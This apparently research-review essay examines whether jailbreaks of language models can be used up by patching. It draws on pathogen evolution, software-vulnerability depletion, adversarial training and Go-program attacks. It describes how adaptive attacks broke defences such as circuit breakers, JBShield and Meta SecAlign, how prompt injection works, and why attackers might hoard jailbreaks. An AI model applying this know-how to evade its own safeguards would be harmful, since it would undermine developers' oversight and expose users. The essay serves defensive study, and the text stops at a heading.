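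Millions of people use the same commercial AI model behind the same classifiers, so a jailbreak that works from one account will usually work from another, much as a disease can spread easily through a field planted with a single variety of wheat. Different models may also share a defence. Zhu and colleagues ran the automated search for Boundary Point Jailbreaking once, and the resulting attack evaded the classifier on all three models that Anthropic protected with it.

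Uniformity also helps the defender. When a developer patches a hosted model, the patch protects every later conversation, whereas a vaccination campaign reaches people one at a time and misses some of them.

Models might acquire some of the variety of living hosts if developers trained them separately. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, tested this with 150 small models. They took 75 models that other researchers had trained from scratch, three on each of 25 collections of text. They then made two versions of each model by giving it the same safety training with the examples in a different order. They recorded how often each version answered each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts, and calculated the correlation between the results for each pair. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two had the same pattern of weaknesses.

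| What the two models share | Correlation | Prompts that reliably work on one model and also do so on the other |
|---|---|---|
| The same initial training | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| The same training text, in separate training runs | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

"Reliably" here means at least nine times in ten. Training models separately changed which attack worked best. Of 91 jailbreak templates, the most successful on one model was also the most successful on a separately trained model in only 27% of pairs. But separate training gave little protection, since the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model worked only about 7% less often on another model trained separately on the same text. The largest of these models had one billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), far fewer than leading commercial models, and the tests did not include classifiers or account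 monitoring.

Even real variety among models would hinder attackers less than variety among hosts hinders pathogens. A pathogen meets hosts more or less by chance, so resistant hosts slow its spread. An attacker can choose which model to use, and needs only one that is capable enough for the task and poorly protected. The biological premise fits AI poorly because attackers face much less variety than pathogens do and can avoid much of it. Defenders can offset this mainly by patching hosted models quickly.

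### Recalling a model

A vaccine can add to a person's immunity, but doctors can't replace the immune system with a better one. Developers can do something close to that with a hosted model because it runs on computers they control, and they can also withdraw the model altogether.

There is a little evidence that such changes can end a family of jailbreaks. The oldest and most widespread family studied in *Do Anything Now* stopped spreading after October 2023, possibly because OpenAI and other companies kept patching their models. But several other large families had stopped spreading before then, and users may have switched to prompts they preferred.

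A replacement model also has different weaknesses. Chang and colleagues point out that a new training run may need its own red-teaming even if the developer reuses the same text. Otherwise, even thorough testing against the old model's worst jailbreaks may miss the ones that work best on the new model.

Once a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, anyone can download and run the model. The developer can publish a corrected version, but attackers can keep the old one, and jailbreaks that work on it will keep working. Attackers can also run the model without the developer's classifiers, try as many prompts as they like without losing an account, and train it further to remove its refusals. Any lasting protection therefore has to be in place before release, which is one reason to remove dangerous knowledge from the training data.

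Whether this premise holds therefore depends on whether the model is hosted or released. A hosted model is much easier to change than a person's immunity. An attacker's copy of a released model is harder to protect than a person, because a person can at least get a booster.

### Jailbreaks held in reserve

An escape variant of a virus spreads if it has an immediate advantage and otherwise usually dies out. An attacker who has found a good jailbreak can instead save it for later. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, a July 2026 post in the newsletter *DL Science*, argues that some attackers have good reason to do so.

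Using a jailbreak makes it easier for the developer to discover and patch, so each use puts the jailbreak's future value at risk. That value could grow as models become more capable, since a jailbreak that unlocks only modest help with a cyberattack today might unlock far more on a later model. An attacker who expects the jailbreak to keep working may therefore gain more by saving it. If attackers do save jailbreaks, defenders would see only the attacks that people were willing to reveal, and safeguards would look stronger than they are.

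Some capable attackers may not have started trying to jailbreak models yet. The post suggests that people with strong cybersecurity skills have so far had little use for jailbreaks because the models were too weak for their purposes. These people would add to the unseen threat even if nobody were hoarding jailbreaks.

The post assumes that attackers think strategically about timing and that defenders strengthen their safeguards after discovering an attack. On the first assumption, its author considers it reasonably likely that some very well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, as groups already do with exploits for software flaws unknown to the maker, but gives no example. The second assumption matters because attackers could otherwise use a jailbreak without risking its loss. The author concedes that this assumption may be false for some developers, since very common jailbreaks sometimes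 work on new models, but thinks that the safeguards of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are improving.

An attacker who waits for a better model also needs the jailbreak to work on that model. The results of Chang and colleagues suggest that it might not. About four in ten of the prompts that worked reliably on one small model did not work reliably on another trained on the same text with the same safety training, and successive commercial models differ much more than those two. However, Zhu and colleagues found that more capable models lost less of their accuracy when jailbroken, which gives attackers a reason to wait. With maximum reasoning, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 scored higher on every test than the older Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

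There is little direct evidence that attackers hold jailbreaks back to wait for a better model. One family of jailbreaks studied in *Do Anything Now* took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit and 109 days to reach websites, and members had asked each other not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection. They were still sharing the prompts among themselves, so this is evidence of secrecy, not of waiting. But secrecy alone is enough to mislead a defender. Disease surveillance can miss a strain while it is rare, but a strain has to infect people to persist, and those infections eventually reveal it. A jailbreak can persist in a private file, so a quiet period after a patch is weaker evidence of success than a fall in infections after a vaccination campaign.

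### Defences modelled on immune memory

Several researchers have used the comparison with immunity to guide the design of defences. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, July 2026) matches patterns of control in living cells to designs for AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as email. Banu lists antigenic drift among the ways pathogens evade immunity, and concludes that "no static defense is perfect against adaptive attackers". He or she recommends updating defences continually, using a variety of them, and sharing signs of new attacks between systems.

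Banu compares this sharing of warnings to herd immunity, but the comparison is loose because a warning protects only the systems that receive it. Banu presents the broader evolutionary comparison cautiously, as an untested way of thinking. When Banu tried using evolutionary search to improve agent designs, it did no better than a simpler method based on random changes.

Three other groups have built defences that learn from the attacks they encounter. All three used fixed sets of attacks in their main experiments, so only the defences adapted. The results show how well each defence handles repeated attacks and similar ones, but they are poor evidence of durability.

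Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Immunization*, store the jailbreak itself. When a detector flags a harmful answer, the system pairs the prompt with a refusal and trains the model on the pair while the model remains in use. They tested the method on small open models, including some that accept images. Attacks that had succeeded almost every time without the defence usually succeeded less than 5% of the time over the whole test, and never in the second half of the main tests. For one set of attacks, the defence needed fewer than ten examples.

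The protection did not always extend to other attacks. After a model had learned to resist the simpler of two image-based attacks, the more complex one still succeeded 84.3% of the time, although a model that had learned from the complex attack resisted the simple one completely. Yu and colleagues reply that their system would learn the second attack too once it appeared. That is true of attacks that the detector notices, but some harmful answers still get out each time attackers switch, much as each new strain of influenza infects people before the vaccine is updated.

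*Immunity Memory-Based Jailbreak Detection* (Leng, Zhang and Zhang, 2025) describes a system that stores the pattern of activity inside a model as it reads a prompt, which is less tied to the wording. The system keeps these patterns for past attacks and for harmless prompts, and checks which group a new prompt resembles more. Two AI agents then draft and review a response to check the verdict, and the system adds the result to its memory. The researchers tested it on five open models and six known types of attack. The paper's summary gives an accuracy of 98%, but the average scores for the five models range from 0.74 to 0.94 out of 1, and accuracy for one type of attack was only 19% on two of the models. Over ten rounds of attacks, detection improved when the system updated its memory, but stayed about level when the researchers switched the updates off.

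*AGENTANTIBODY* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different threat, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email. Its system records attacks in abstract terms: what they try to make the agent do, how they present the request, and how the request relates to the user's task. It also learns limits that the user never stated, such as not sending internal documents outside the company without confirmation. The researchers tested it on three sets of tasks with four models. Starting with an empty memory, the system let through an average of 35.0% of the first five attacks, but only 6.1% of all 80. By then it had stored an average of 2.44 records, so most of its protection came from applying an old record to a new attack.

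To measure what the abstraction contributes, Weng and colleagues also replaced the abstract records with the exact text of past attacks and reran the tests. The attack success rate rose from 2.5% to 100% in the tests of unstated limits, and from 11.7% to 27.5% in long, open-ended tasks. A memory of exact wording is like an antibody that fits only one strain, and an attacker can change the wording with almost no effort. To get past the abstract records, a new attack had to differ in structure. Because the 80 attacks were drawn at random, the results don't show how hard it would be for someone to design such an attack deliberately.

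## Whether the supply of jailbreaks can run out

The arms-race view of patching assumes that another jailbreak always exists and that attackers can find it with little effort. The second assumption could be false even if the first is true. Two mathematical results address the first. The best evidence on the second comes from ordinary software, where security researchers have argued for two decades about whether fixing flaws uses up the supply.

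### Vassilev's proof

Vassilev published his proof in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026. It adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true mathematical statement. Vassilev treats an AI system's guardrails (all its safeguards together) as such a set of rules.

He starts from three premises. A prompt is a string of text and can have any length. Everything an AI system does is computation, so its guardrails amount to a checker, a program that accepts a statement about a prompt only if the statement is true and comes with a valid proof. And there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding harmless text. The argument then runs as follows, using a version of Gödel's theorem from 1974 by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin:

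1. Choose a large number n, and consider the statement "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than n bits".
2. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, the statement is true of some of them.
3. Now write a program that goes through every forbidden prompt and every possible proof, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of the statement.
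4. This program is short, because n is the only part of it that changes, and a number as large as a million takes up only 20 bits. If n is large enough, the whole program is shorter than n bits.
5. If the program ever output a prompt, a short program would have produced something that provably needs a long one. So it never outputs anything, and the checker never accepts a proof of the statement, even where the statement is true.

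The contradiction is like the one in the phrase "the smallest number that takes more than twenty words to describe", which describes that number in only eleven words.

Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, which goes further than the five steps justify. The statement that the checker can't prove is about the length of a program, and a guardrail doesn't need to know that length to block the prompt. A rule that blocked every prompt would stop every jailbreak, so a proof that jailbreaks must exist has to use the requirement that the model answer harmless prompts. Vassilev's definition of alignment includes this requirement, but his proof doesn't use it. His conclusion may well be true of any useful model, and experts' continuing success at jailbreaking supports it, but the mathematics alone doesn't establish it.

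*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) derives a related limit from Rice's theorem, which rules out any general procedure for deciding whether a program's behaviour has a given property. Here too, a developer can avoid jailbreaks by blocking whatever the safeguards can't verify as harmless, but this produces false positives.

Real models accept prompts of limited length, so in principle a developer could test them all. Vassilev has a second version of his theorem for this case, but in practice there are too many prompts to test. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ strings of 100 words.

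The proof doesn't provide a method for finding the next jailbreak or show how long the search will take. Vassilev addresses the effort involved with a separate argument in NIST's June 2026 announcement of the proof. Attacks on unknown flaws in conventional software have often needed the resources of a state, but guardrails have to interpret human language, and its ambiguity gives attackers practically limitless ways to disguise a harmful request. This is a good reason to expect many jailbreaks, but it doesn't establish what fraction of attempts will succeed.

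### A proof that includes the length of the prompt

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a limit that does say something about the jailbreak itself. They assume that a model's output is a mixture of a well-behaved part and an ill-behaved part. Before any prompt, the ill-behaved part has a share α, which may be tiny. Each sentence of a suitable prompt is more typical of the ill-behaved part, so it increases that part's weight, much as evidence increases the odds of a hypothesis. If each sentence supplies on average at least an amount β of such evidence, a prompt of this many sentences is enough:

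L = (1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

Here ε is the gap that remains between the model's behaviour and that of the ill-behaved part, and the logarithms are natural. A prompt of this kind exists for any α greater than zero, however small.

Because of the logarithm, training that makes bad behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only 6.9/β sentences to the prompt an attacker needs. In experiments with Meta's Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated β at between 5 and 20, so the addition would be between a third of a sentence and one and a half sentences. They also found that β was about five times larger in a model trained to be helpful and harmless than in one without that training. They conjecture that such training might make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out.

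Some defences force attackers to write longer prompts than others do. If the developer places its own instructions before the user's text, the attacker's prompt has to grow in proportion to the length of those instructions. Generating n answers and choosing the best-behaved one adds only log(n)/β sentences to the prompt the attacker needs.

Wolf and colleagues prove their theorem by constructing the prompt. On one Llama model, about three sentences were enough, as the theory predicted. But they built their prompts using a second model that they had trained to misbehave, and a short prompt can be very hard to find without such help. The behaviours they tested were disagreeableness and opposition to immigration, not help with weapons or cyberattacks. The theorem covers only the model, so a separate classifier could still block a prompt that the model would have obeyed. It also doesn't apply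 if the model cannot produce the behaviour at all, which is another argument for removing dangerous knowledge from training data.

### Sparse and dense flaws in software

In 2014 the security writer Bruce Schneier asked whether software flaws are sparse or dense. Geer (2015) argues in *The Undiscovered* that the answer determines whether fixing a flaw is worthwhile. Fixing one flaw out of six is a substantial improvement, but fixing one out of six thousand has no detectable effect, and the money would be better spent elsewhere.

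Experts disagree about whether the supply of software flaws can run out. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) quotes Geer's view that flaws are scarce enough for a buyer to corner the world market in them. It also quotes Schneier's view that they are plentiful but unevenly distributed, so removing the many easy ones greatly improves security. The paper itself argues that any modern software in use always contains more flaws. Errata Security's *vulns are sparse, code is dense* (2016) proposes that flaws are sparse in heavily studied programs such as the Chrome browser, where each fix helps, but that people keep writing new code with new flaws.

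In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) examined whether the supply of security flaws was running out in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long prioritized security. They studied a period of seven and a half years, concentrating on flaws that were already present at the start. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Using a statistical model, they estimated that 67.6% of the old flaws had been found by the end. But half of those found had gone unreported for at least 2.6 years.

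Nobody recorded how hard people were searching, so the decline could mean either that fewer flaws remained or that fewer people were looking. OpenBSD was also a favourable case. Ozment and Schechter chose it partly in response to Rescorla's *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* (2004), which had found no convincing decline in three of four other operating systems. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, later extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser. Both programs became more secure with age, but newer developers did not necessarily write more secure code.

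A software flaw can last for years if its finder keeps it secret. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study from the research organisation RAND, uses data on more than 200 exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw. None of the flaws had a public fix when the exploits' developers found them. The exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years before the flaw became public. A quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years.

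Ablon and Bogart also estimated that somebody else found and disclosed the same flaw in 0.87% of cases within 90 days, about 5.7% within a year, and 40% over the full 14 years of data. In a different set of flaws, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) found more overlap in *Taking Stock*, with 12.7% overall and a range from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for the Android phone system. Part of the difference may be due to who was searching, since Ablon and Bogart suggest that people who keep their exploits private look for different flaws, and use different techniques, from people who publish theirs. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* adds that Ablon and Bogart counted only rediscoveries that became public, while an intelligence agency that found the same flaw would probably have kept quiet.

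Low overlap is hard to interpret because two searchers will rarely find the same flaw if there are thousands of easy ones, or if there are only a few dozen that are all very hard to find. Ablon and Bogart mention both explanations. A fix makes almost no difference in the first case, but in the second it forces the attacker to begin another long search.

AI searches have since shown that people missed many software flaws. Shostack + Friends Blog quotes Anthropic as estimating that its AI search of open-source software was on track to find nearly 3,900 serious flaws, and as saying that flaws are now easy to find compared with fixing them. Some software that seemed to be running out of flaws may still have had flaws that people could not find. The same could be true of jailbreaks, so even when human testers can no longer find new ways past a safeguard, improved automated search might find more.

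### Which picture fits language models

*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains much of the case for dense jailbreaks. In older research on image recognition, an attacker could change each pixel only slightly, and the attack succeeded if the system gave the wrong label. Researchers could therefore search systematically for the worst attack and sometimes prove that a defence would stop every attack within the limit. Jailbreaks have no comparable limit, since any text might work, and "harmful" has no formal definition.

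Rando and colleagues also describe a counterargument. An image classifier has to give the right answer for every picture, whereas a language model only has to avoid certain content, such as instructions for making explosives, whatever the prompt. If a safeguard could reliably recognise that content in the model's answers, the endless variety of prompts would matter much less. They reply that dangerous knowledge can take many forms, so it is still hard to establish that a model will never reveal it.

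Open-ended input does not by itself make jailbreaks dense. Vassilev's own premise is that anyone can turn one jailbreak into infinitely many by adding harmless text. A single patch might still stop them all. It is therefore more useful to count distinct weaknesses, where two jailbreaks exploit the same weakness if one reasonable patch would stop both. There could be few weaknesses even though there are infinitely many prompts.

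Weaknesses may also come in clusters. Schneier on Security's *On Vulnerability-Adjacent Vulnerabilities* describes a talk by a Google researcher about software companies whose fixes were so narrow that attackers only had to adjust their exploits. In one case, attackers quickly exploited at least five previously unknown flaws of the same type while Microsoft issued one update after another. Flaws can be rare in a program overall but common near a known one, and the same may be true of jailbreaks.

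Depletion also takes time, and developers may replace a language model before it is complete. At the end of the OpenBSD study, at least 61% of the code was unchanged from seven and a half years earlier, so fixes to that code remained useful. AI companies often replace their leading models within a year. If testers found a model's weaknesses as slowly as OpenBSD's old flaws were found, the company would retire the model before they had found half of them. Its successor would share some of these weaknesses and have others of its own, as the small models that Chang and colleagues trained separately did. Depletion is more plausible in the parts of a safeguard that developers carry over from one model to the next, such as a classifier that protects several models in turn or a growing collection of known jailbreaks used in training.

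The supply of jailbreaks can also differ between attackers. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may generally be harder to attack, but in early 2025 they saw barely any improvement against the strongest attacks. This fits Schneier's description of flaws as plentiful but unevenly distributed. Patching may use up the jailbreaks that an amateur could find while leaving plenty that experts can find.

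### How to measure what is left

Geer borrows two methods from wildlife biology. To count the frogs in a pond, a biologist catches some, marks and releases them, and later catches a second sample. If the first sample has n₁ frogs, the second has n₂, and m of the second are marked, the pond contains about n₁ × n₂ / m frogs.

Two independent red teams could do the same with a safeguard. Suppose each finds 40 weaknesses. If both teams found 20 of the same ones, the estimated total is 80, and the teams have already found 60 of them. If they share only two, the estimate is 800. The method assumes that all weaknesses are equally easy to find. When some are much easier, both teams find those, the overlap rises, and the estimate comes out too low. Geer describes one remedy, which is to group weaknesses by difficulty and estimate each group separately.

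The second method removes the frogs. If a biologist catches 78 on the first hunt and 57 on an equally long second hunt, the pond held about 78² / (78 − 57), or 290, at the start. If the catch doesn't fall, the population is too large for the hunts to reduce it noticeably. A bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws, works in much the same way if the company patches each weakness before the search continues and records how many hours people spend searching. The OpenBSD study lacked data on search hours.

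Using both methods would help resolve the ambiguity in RAND's results. Geer proposed the methods for software, and the interpretations below extend them to jailbreaks.

| Overlap between independent searchers | Weaknesses found per hour as patches accumulate | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Falling | Weaknesses are sparse and patches are using them up |
| Low | High and steady | Weaknesses are dense and cheap to find |
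| Low | Low from the start | Weaknesses are hard to find, whatever their number |
| High | Steady | Patches are failing, or updates keep adding similar weaknesses |

Companies would need to count carefully. Rando and colleagues note that developers often update their systems without announcing it, so two teams that seem to be testing the same safeguard may be testing different versions. Researchers also commonly use another AI model to judge whether a jailbreak worked, and many of these judges count any answer other than a refusal as a success, even a harmless one. This would make weaknesses look denser than they are.

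Another source of error is that attackers, unlike frogs, may try to stay out of the sample. *To Burn or Not to Burn* (Geer and Callas, 2017) stresses that security involves "sentient opponents". A group that wants its jailbreaks to last has a reason to look where bounty hunters don't, and it will not report what it finds. The participants in a bounty can therefore be running out of jailbreaks to find while a well-funded group still has a supply.

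## What adversarial training protects against

A bug bounty protects people only once the developer acts on the weaknesses it uncovers, for example through adversarial training. If the model learns to resist only the exact attacks it trains on, patching removes jailbreaks one at a time, and there may be very many of them. If it learns something more general, a single patch could also stop attacks that nobody has tried yet. Researchers have tested which of these happens in image recognition, the board game Go and language models.

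### The set of permitted attacks

The standard mathematical description of adversarial training comes from image recognition. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, look for the model settings θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a picture, y is its correct label, and δ is an attacker's change to the picture. The loss L measures how wrong the model's answer is, and E is the average over many pictures. S is the set of changes the attacker may make, for example those that alter each pixel by no more than a small amount.

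The maximum represents the attacker, who picks the most harmful permitted change, and the minimum represents the defender, who adjusts the model so that even the worst permitted change does little harm. In practice, an algorithm attacks the model, the developer trains the model on the results, and the algorithm then attacks the improved model.

If the loss is small for every change in S, no permitted attack can fool the model. This guarantee does not extend to changes outside S, and training can even make those more dangerous. Suppose training has to choose between two models with these invented losses:

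| | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Model 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If S contains only attacks A and B, training picks Model 1, because its worst loss is 1, compared with 3 for Model 2. Attack C then does three times as much harm to Model 1 as it would have done to Model 2. If S contains all three attacks, training picks Model 2.

With this method, Mądry and colleagues trained a model that read more than 89% of handwritten digits correctly under the strongest attacks they tried. On small colour photographs, a harder task, accuracy was 46%. To check that their algorithm was finding nearly the worst permitted changes, they restarted the search from 100,000 random points for several pictures, and it almost always ended at a similar loss.

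Developers of language models can't rely on either part of this. Rando and colleagues point out that jailbreaks have no agreed limit that could define S. Automated searches also miss attacks that people find. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), an automated search broke the defences in 69% of a selected set of scenarios, while human red-teamers collectively broke them in all of those scenarios. In effect, S is whatever attacks the developer collects or generates. It is very small when the developer patches a jailbreak from a few examples, and larger when the developer uses written rules to generate training data for a classifier.

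### How far protection carries over

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, measured accuracy outside S. They trained an image model against one type of attack, which changes pixel values by a limited total amount, and the model classified 69.7% of pictures correctly under that attack. Its accuracy was 2.08% under an attack that slightly shifts parts of the picture and 44.94% under one that alters colours.

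Much of this weakness was avoidable. Dai and colleagues proved that the gap between a model's losses under two attacks depends on how far each attack can move the model's output scores. They therefore penalized any movement of the scores during training, even when the model still gave the right label. This raised accuracy under the shifting attack from 2.08% to 48.23%, although the model had not been trained on that attack. The penalty roughly doubled the training time and lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by about two percentage points. In another run, a weaker penalty raised accuracy under the shifting attack only to 17.44%, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

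Protection also carries over unevenly to other attacks in language models. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) compared two similar models. One was an open model that other researchers had trained against a single automated attack, and the other had only ordinary refusal training. That attack succeeded 7.8% of the time on the first model and 88.7% on the second. Jailbreaks written by people succeeded 14.2% of the time on the first and 77.4% on the second. But two other automated attacks succeeded 59.9% and 68.7% of the time on the adversarially trained model, compared with 69.5% and 85.8% on the ordinary one. The models also differed in other parts of their training, so the comparison is rough.

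In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) at the research institute FAR.AI tested whether adversarial training against one attack also protects against another. They trained language models on classification tasks, such as recognising spam. Training against a strong attack also protected models of every size against a weaker one. Training against the weaker attack, which used random text, worked poorly against the strong one. It reduced the strong attack's success rate on small models from above 95% to below 75%, and helped large models less.

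Howe and colleagues also moved the attack text from the end of the input, where it always appeared in training. When they moved it slightly earlier, large models kept most of their protection, but some small models stopped improving. When they moved it to the beginning, no model of any size was reliably protected, even though a person would regard it as the same attack.

### Three defences of a Go program

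*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reported an AI opponent, called an adversary, that could reliably beat KataGo, the leading open-source Go program. The adversary is a weak player that loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by capturing a large ring of its stones, because KataGo misjudges how safe such rings are. One of the researchers learned the technique and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. Go should be one of the easiest places to make an AI system robust, because the best programs play far better than any person, an attacker can choose only among legal moves, and every game has a clear winner.

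Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developers had introduced the simplest in December 2022. KataGo learns by playing against itself, and they started a small share of these games, at first 0.08%, from positions typical of the ring attack. The defended program never lost to the original adversary, but after Tseng and colleagues trained that adversary further against it, the adversary won 92% of games with only a slight variant of its old strategy.

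For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of training. In each round they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. Given a moderate amount of time to search for good moves, each new version of KataGo beat almost all the adversaries it had already played. But the final adversary beat the final version of KataGo in 90% of games, and another adversary that was not part of the nine rounds beat it in 81%.

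| Defence | New adversary's strategy | Adversary's win rate | Attacker's computing as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions from known attacks | Ring attack | 92% | 8% |
| Positions from known attacks | A different weakness | 91% | 6% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring attack, from the final round | 90% | 26% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring attack, from a separate adversary | 81% | Under 5% |

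The third defence was a different design of neural network, in case the usual design caused the weakness. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program from scratch to the level of top professionals. The original adversary, which had never played this program, won 2.5% of games against it, and 78% after further training. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that the practice games cause the weakness, since a program that only plays a copy of itself may never have to deal with a strategy it doesn't use.

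### Drift within one family of attacks

Most of the reliable new attacks on KataGo were versions of the ring attack that differed in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it. These differences hardly matter to a human player, who can learn to defend against all the versions at once. KataGo learned to handle each version it encountered without learning what they had in common.

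This resembles antigenic drift within one lineage of influenza, where small changes let the virus escape existing antibodies. KataGo seems to have learned to recognise features of the attack that an adversary could easily change, rather than the ring, which was the feature that mattered. The comparison is an inference from the results, and Tseng and colleagues do not discuss influenza.

The new attacks might also resemble the older ones because several of the new adversaries began as copies of older adversaries and inherited the ring attack. The separate adversary is good evidence against this, because it started from an early version that did not yet use the ring attack and still arrived at it. The weakness was evidently still there and still among the easiest to find. However, an adversary that started from the same early version and trained against the simpler defence found the different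 weakness listed in the table, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, with disastrous results later in the game. A defence that covered every form of the ring attack would still have faced this one.

The nine rounds of adversarial training made KataGo harder to beat only when it examined many possible continuations before each move, and even then not against every adversary. KataGo plays better when it examines more continuations, but the original adversary had quickly learned to beat the undefended program even when it searched more deeply. Against the defended program, the separate adversary won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 continuations per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. At 256 continuations, the separate adversary learned to win sooner than the original adversary had against the undefended program. The adversary from the final round still won 42% of games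 when KataGo examined 65,536 continuations.

### More training against more attack

The amount of computation matters in the same way for language models, and Howe and colleagues measured it for both attackers and defenders, using models with 7.6 million to 12 billion parameters. Before adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On the spam task, a model with over 50 times as many parameters as another was easier to fool.

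Adversarial training helped models of every size. Each round added 200 new attacks that an algorithm had tailored to the current version of the model. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. On the spam task, adversarial training cut the success rate of one attack from 50% to under 10% while using only 0.001% as much compute as the model's original training.

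Attackers also benefited steadily from more computing. Howe and colleagues calculated how much computing an attacker needed to succeed 2% of the time as the defender trained for longer. At every model size, when the defender doubled its computing, the attacker could maintain that success rate by less than doubling its own. For example, if the attacker's computing had to grow only as the square root of the defender's, a defender who used 100 times as much would force the attacker to use only 10 times as much.

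After the same amount of adversarial training, larger models took more computing to attack, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed public data on the same family of models and found a compatible trend. The computing needed for adversarial training to bring attack success below 10% grew as the model's size to the power of 0.60. A model ten times larger would need about four times as much, although the statistical uncertainty allows anything from about 2.6 to 6 times. The defence would therefore take up a shrinking share of the total computing budget as models grow.

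Neither result directly measures the effort a jailbreak takes. Howe and colleagues' attacks worked on one input at a time, so the attacker had to repeat the search for every new input, whereas a universal jailbreak can be reused once it is found.

### Training on a model's internal activity

People can word a request for help with a weapon in endless ways, but the model's internal activity may be similar whenever it starts to help. Some researchers therefore train on that activity instead of the prompts. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) choose the disturbance to the activity that pushes the model hardest towards a harmful answer, and train the model to refuse anyway. In the formula, S becomes a set of internal disturbances with a definite size limit, which text lacks.

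Before this training, six kinds of attack succeeded against Meta's Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters between 8.6% and 48.8% of the time. Afterward, none succeeded more than 6.8% of the time. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. On an older Llama model, the method mostly matched or beat adversarial training on prompts, with over 700 times fewer training calculations. Sheshadri and colleagues could still jailbreak the model by hand, though they found it relatively difficult.

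Zou and colleagues went further and called their method, circuit breakers, "attack-agnostic". They train a model so that whenever its internal activity starts to resemble the activity behind harmful answers, it shifts to a different pattern and the answer breaks down. They reason that this activity doesn't depend on which attack produced it, so the developer needs to cover the harmful answers rather than the attacks. On the same Llama 3 model, the method cut the average success rate of a range of attacks not used in training from 38.1% to 3.8%, with almost no loss of ability.

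The claim of breadth failed under stronger tests. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) made a few simple changes to one kind of attack that Zou and colleagues had tried, and it then succeeded every time. That attack alters the numbers a model converts its prompt into, which users of a hosted chatbot can't do. But in 2025, Nasr and colleagues also succeeded 100% of the time with ordinary text, by training an AI system to write prompts against this defence.

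Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences, including circuit breakers, and their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Most of the papers introducing these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Three of the 12 defences relied on training against attacks that the defences' designers had generated beforehand. One of these was Meta SecAlign, which protects AI agents against prompt injection. An attack that adapted to it succeeded 96% of the time, compared with only 2% for a fixed set of attacks.

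A defence can also fail even after its designers have tested it against adapted attacks. JBShield is a detector that looks for two warning signs in a model's internal activity and blocks a prompt only if both are present. Its designers reported that in some settings no attacks succeeded, including attacks modified to weaken one of the signs. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) built a better attack that got past the detector 46.2% of the time on average. JBShield also has a second component that steers the model's answers, and with both components active the attack still succeeded up to 30.7% of the time.

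Derya and Sunar then designed a replacement, which checks for consistency across many layers of the model instead of relying on one layer for each sign. When they attacked it with full knowledge of how it worked, their best attack succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computing. This is encouraging, but JBShield's designers could once have reported similar results, and no independent researchers had yet tried to break the replacement.

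Measurements of attack difficulty like this one are rare. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, not how hard it was to break. Their results show that these defences did not stop the attacks, but leave open whether they made the attacks much harder.

Adapting an attack to a defence does not always make it stronger. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) compared adapted and unadapted versions of three attacks on eight defences of a Google model. The unadapted version did better in eight of the 24 cases, so a careful tester would run both.

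### Attackers that keep learning

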